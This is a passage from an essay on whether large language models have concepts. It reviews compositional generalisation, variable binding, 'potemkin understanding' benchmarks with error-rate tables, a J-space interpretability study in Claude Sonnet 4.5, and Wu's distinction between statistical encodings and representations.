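Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a combination that wasn't in it. Researchers therefore create small artificial datasets, leave certain combinations out of the training examples, and test a network on the missing ones. In one kind of task, the network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" might appear in training only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the girl", and in the test as an object, as in "The girl saw the hedgehog".

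Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect at tests of this sort, in which a familiar word appears in a familiar structure. But in a 2022 study by Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller, transformers failed almost completely when the structure itself was new. For example, a network might learn from sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table", where "on the table" describes the object, and then fail on "The cake on the table burned", where it describes the subject. Networks also failed when the test sentences had more of these phrases in a row than the training sentences did, as in "the cake on the table in the kitchen of the house by the river".

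Later work that Millière and Buckner describe suggests that the tests' design was partly to blame. Networks were picking up accidental features of the formulas, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers rewrote the training data to remove these features without changing the meanings, standard transformers improved significantly on new structures.

The Generality Constraint requires the easier of the two abilities, because filling the empty squares of the child's grid only involves putting familiar words into a familiar structure. These networks therefore come close to meeting the constraint within their tiny languages, although translating a sentence into a formula may fall well short of thinking about a hedgehog.

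In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small, randomly generated languages instead of one large dataset. The network had to work out the rules of each language from a few examples. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In the next language, the same words would mean something else, so memorising their meanings would not help. After this training, the network followed instructions in new mini-languages as accurately as people did. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, who aren't perfectly systematic either.

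Critics reply that the network's success was brittle. According to Millière and Buckner, it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, depended on arbitrary details such as which label went with which meaning, and couldn't handle more repetitions than its training included. A person who understood "three times" would have no trouble with "five times". The failure resembles quus, and I find it more damaging than the mistakes the network shares with people. But this network learned only from miniature languages, so its failure doesn't show that networks in general must fail in the same way.

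### Keeping red with the cup

A system that can recombine concepts also needs to keep track of which goes with which. If you hear that the cup is red and the hat is green, but remember only a cup, a hat, red and green, you can't tell which object was which color. Computer scientists call the solution variable binding. Ordinary programs do it by storing a value under a name, such as *cup = red*, and looking it up later.

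In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models have a mechanism for this, at least on certain tasks. The model adds a vector to its state for a thing, and a matching vector to its state for the property that belongs to it. In a simplified form, the states might be

cup + **t₁**, red + **t₁**, hat + **t₂**, green + **t₂**

where **t₁** and **t₂** work like cloakroom tickets. To answer a question about the cup, the model finds the colour with the same ticket. The tickets don't mean anything themselves, so the model can use the same pair for a new cup and hat, or for Alice and Bob and the cities they live in.

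Millière and Buckner describe two further studies from 2025. Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial task that required variable binding, and found that it had learned to use its vectors as a memory with addresses. Tang and colleagues worked out how a transformer handled new combinations in another artificial task. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, passed along the positions of words, and others retrieved the items that a function applied to.

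These results are good evidence against the idea that a network can only associate red with cups in general. They are weaker evidence that it contains a symbolic program of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, and researchers still disagree about whether it does. Keeping track of a red cup also doesn't show that the network can infer what follows from the cup being red.

### Defining a concept and using it

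In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use the concepts they could define. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the result rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly elaborate fronts with nothing behind them.

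One argument begins with why exams work for people. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will define haikus incorrectly and make the same mistake in every one she writes, so a single question can reveal the problem. People could in theory misunderstand haikus in countless ways, but they do so in only a few.

To make this exact, let *x* be anything that might be a definition or an example of a concept, and let *f**(*x*) be 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. A person's interpretation of the concept is another such function, *f*. A set of questions *S* is a keystone set if, for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

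if *f*(*x*) = *f**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f**

and no smaller set would do. So a person who gets all the questions in *S* right must have understood the concept. But this is only guaranteed for people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that the same questions are a valid test for language models if models can interpret the concept in just the ways people can. (Strictly, it would be enough if models had no misunderstandings that people lack.)

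A driving test depends on the same kind of assumption. The examiner can pass a human driver after half an hour because people who steer and park well can also recognise a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat, but a computer that parks perfectly might fail to recognise her.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy, the sunk cost fallacy and Pareto optimality (when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task involving that concept. In classification, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. The items included poems from recent competitions and 40 posts, labelled by behavioural scientists for psychological biases, from a Reddit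 forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In generation, the model had to produce an example that met certain conditions, such as a game with a given number of players. In editing, it had to change or complete something, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The models got the following percentages wrong.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
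| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

I halved the published classification figures, which average 55 per cent, to give the share of answers that were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing, which would get half the answers wrong, would score 100.

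Because a definition alone might be too easy a test, even for people, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter one, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well. Models that passed the stricter test were only modestly more likely to succeed on ten further examples.

The researchers also tested whether the models misinterpreted concepts consistently or had no stable interpretation of them. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so its mistakes may have come from a stable misunderstanding or a lack of skill.

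In a final experiment, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded the answers. On a scale where guessing would score 100, the rate of wrong grades averaged 62. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on the models' misunderstandings, because the test misses wrong answers that a model approves.

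### What the failures show

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, criticises the study for not giving people the same tasks. It points out that students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. It also objects to the use of Reddit posts and to the doubling of the error rates. The post halves all the figures in its version of the main table, but the original caption says that only the classification figures were doubled. It still accepts the results as some evidence that the models were bad at generalising.

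I think the lack of a human comparison is the most serious of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail these tasks. Many people know what a Shakespearean sonnet is but couldn't write a decent one. Rhyme may be especially difficult for a model that receives words as tokens and has never heard them. A deaf poet might understand what rhyme is and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme. This objection applies less to classification because it requires less skill, and the models made the fewest mistakes overall on that task.

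The argument that a model can pass an exam without having what the exam tests for in people seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on the error rates. But it also applies to failures. If models can fail in ways that people don't, a failure that would prove misunderstanding in a person may have some other cause in a model.

Developers have since replaced all seven models, and no one seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of 2026. The closest thing to a repeat is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up that tested the consistency of ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. Each model tried to produce an example with a certain property, then judged whether the example had it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when their example was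 valid, but only 0.67 when it was invalid.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on valid examples. But when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" was correct, and then answer the new question, it scored 0.13, which is not clearly better than guessing. So newer models can also give answers that don't fit what they have just written. However, such scores evidently depend a great deal on which concepts and questions the researchers choose. GPT-4o was the least consistent of the models tested in 2025, but in 2026 its answers were almost perfectly consistent on several tests about examples and their properties.

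A model can be consistent without being accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig also looked at medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat them. Within a single model, though, the concepts it used most consistently weren't especially prone to mistakes. The difference between models may arise because some tend to approve whatever they are shown, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

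*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) describes a more direct way to compare how people and models learn. A child who can do long division can normally subtract. When a model answers a question correctly, the researchers calculate what share of the simpler prerequisite questions it also answers correctly. If the model's knowledge were organised like a person's, this share would be close to 1. A low share would show that exams written for people are a poor guide to what the model can do, but the model might still have the concept of division.

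### What a model can report and reason with

Researchers can also look inside a model for states that it uses in many different tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with what happens when you read. Your brain adjusts your posture and turns lines on the page into words, but you can't describe how. If the words bring a picture to mind, however, you can describe the picture or use it to plan an outing.

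Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find states that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity **h** would change the activity in the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. They then took the average over a thousand texts:

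J = average of ∂**h**(last layer) / ∂**h**(this layer)

If we multiply the model's activity by J and convert the result into words as the model does at its last layer, we get a list of words that the activity tends to make the model output. Averaging over contexts matters because a state that leads to the word "Spanish" in only one context may have little to do with Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states they found this way the J-space.

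When the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, its J-space contained 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither number. This is some evidence that the model has the stronger ability Camp describes. An instruction started the calculation, but the 9 appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its J-space state for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and named the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still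 wrote in Spanish.

So the model seems to have used one state to answer questions about the language and other machinery to write in it. The difference is a little like the one between a child who never confuses "rake" with "lake" and an adult who can also think about the sound *r*. A single change affected several of the model's answers, each in the way the question required. This is better evidence of a concept than making a model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Removing the strongest J-space states damaged the model's flexible reasoning but left most of its basic abilities intact.

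The method identifies only states that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Because it selects states by the words they tend to produce, it can't show by itself that a state is about the Spanish language rather than the word "Spanish". But the change from pesetas to francs suggests that the state does much more than produce that word. Gurnee and colleagues studied their own company's model, but the neural network researcher Neel Nanda independently repeated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

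Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain behind the comparison, list several differences between the J-space and its human counterpart. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals round in loops, which a language model largely lacks, and the model has no body or lasting memory of events. The J-space can also hold about 25 words at a time, while people can usually keep only three or four items in mind, although many of the words are parts of the same idea. These differences matter more to whether the model is conscious than to whether it has concepts, unless we adopt one of Shea's more demanding definitions.

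A further experiment could combine this method with the work on binding. Researchers could tell a model about a red cup and a green hat, replace the state for red with the one for blue, and then ask whether the cup matches a blue plate, whether it is the colour of blood, and what colour the hat is. A model with a usable concept of red should change its first two answers but not the third.

### Content or statistics

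Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes statistical encodings from content-manipulable representations, which might make us doubt even this result. A statistical encoding is a state that captures regularities in data, as a language model's vectors do. A content-manipulable representation is a state that a system uses according to what the state is about. In Wu's view, making an encoding more complicated doesn't turn it into such a representation. It remains an encoding if later processing responds only to where it lies among the patterns in the data.

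Wu sets three conditions for a content-manipulable representation. The state must stand for something, later processing must respond to what it stands for, and the state must be able to be wrong. The last condition is strict because the error has to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Wu treats inference and free recombination as symptoms that such states usually produce, not as conditions. The program that combined *F*, *G*, *a* and *b* according to rules therefore showed a symptom without having such a representation, because nothing settled what its symbols stood for.

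According to Wu, it isn't clear that language models have ever acquired such states. Wu also argues that the main theories of mind can't explain how anything first acquires them, because each theory assumes at some point that the system is already organised to represent things. If this is right, we can't find out whether a model has acquired them by checking whether it went through the right process, since nobody knows what that process is.

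The second condition is hard to apply. When the state for French leads to "Bonjour" and "franc", a sceptic can say, as Titus does of ChatGPT, that the model is only following patterns in text. To answer the sceptic, we would need cases where the patterns alone would not be enough, such as questions about an invented country whose currency the model has read about only once.

The third condition is easier to test. A frog that snaps at a pellet may do the same a moment later, without treating the first attempt as a mistake. But GPT-4o, when asked, answered that its own poem didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues present this as a sign that it didn't understand rhyme, but it is also some evidence that the model could treat its own output as a mistake. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o did so only when asked. It would be stronger if the model had changed the word unprompted.
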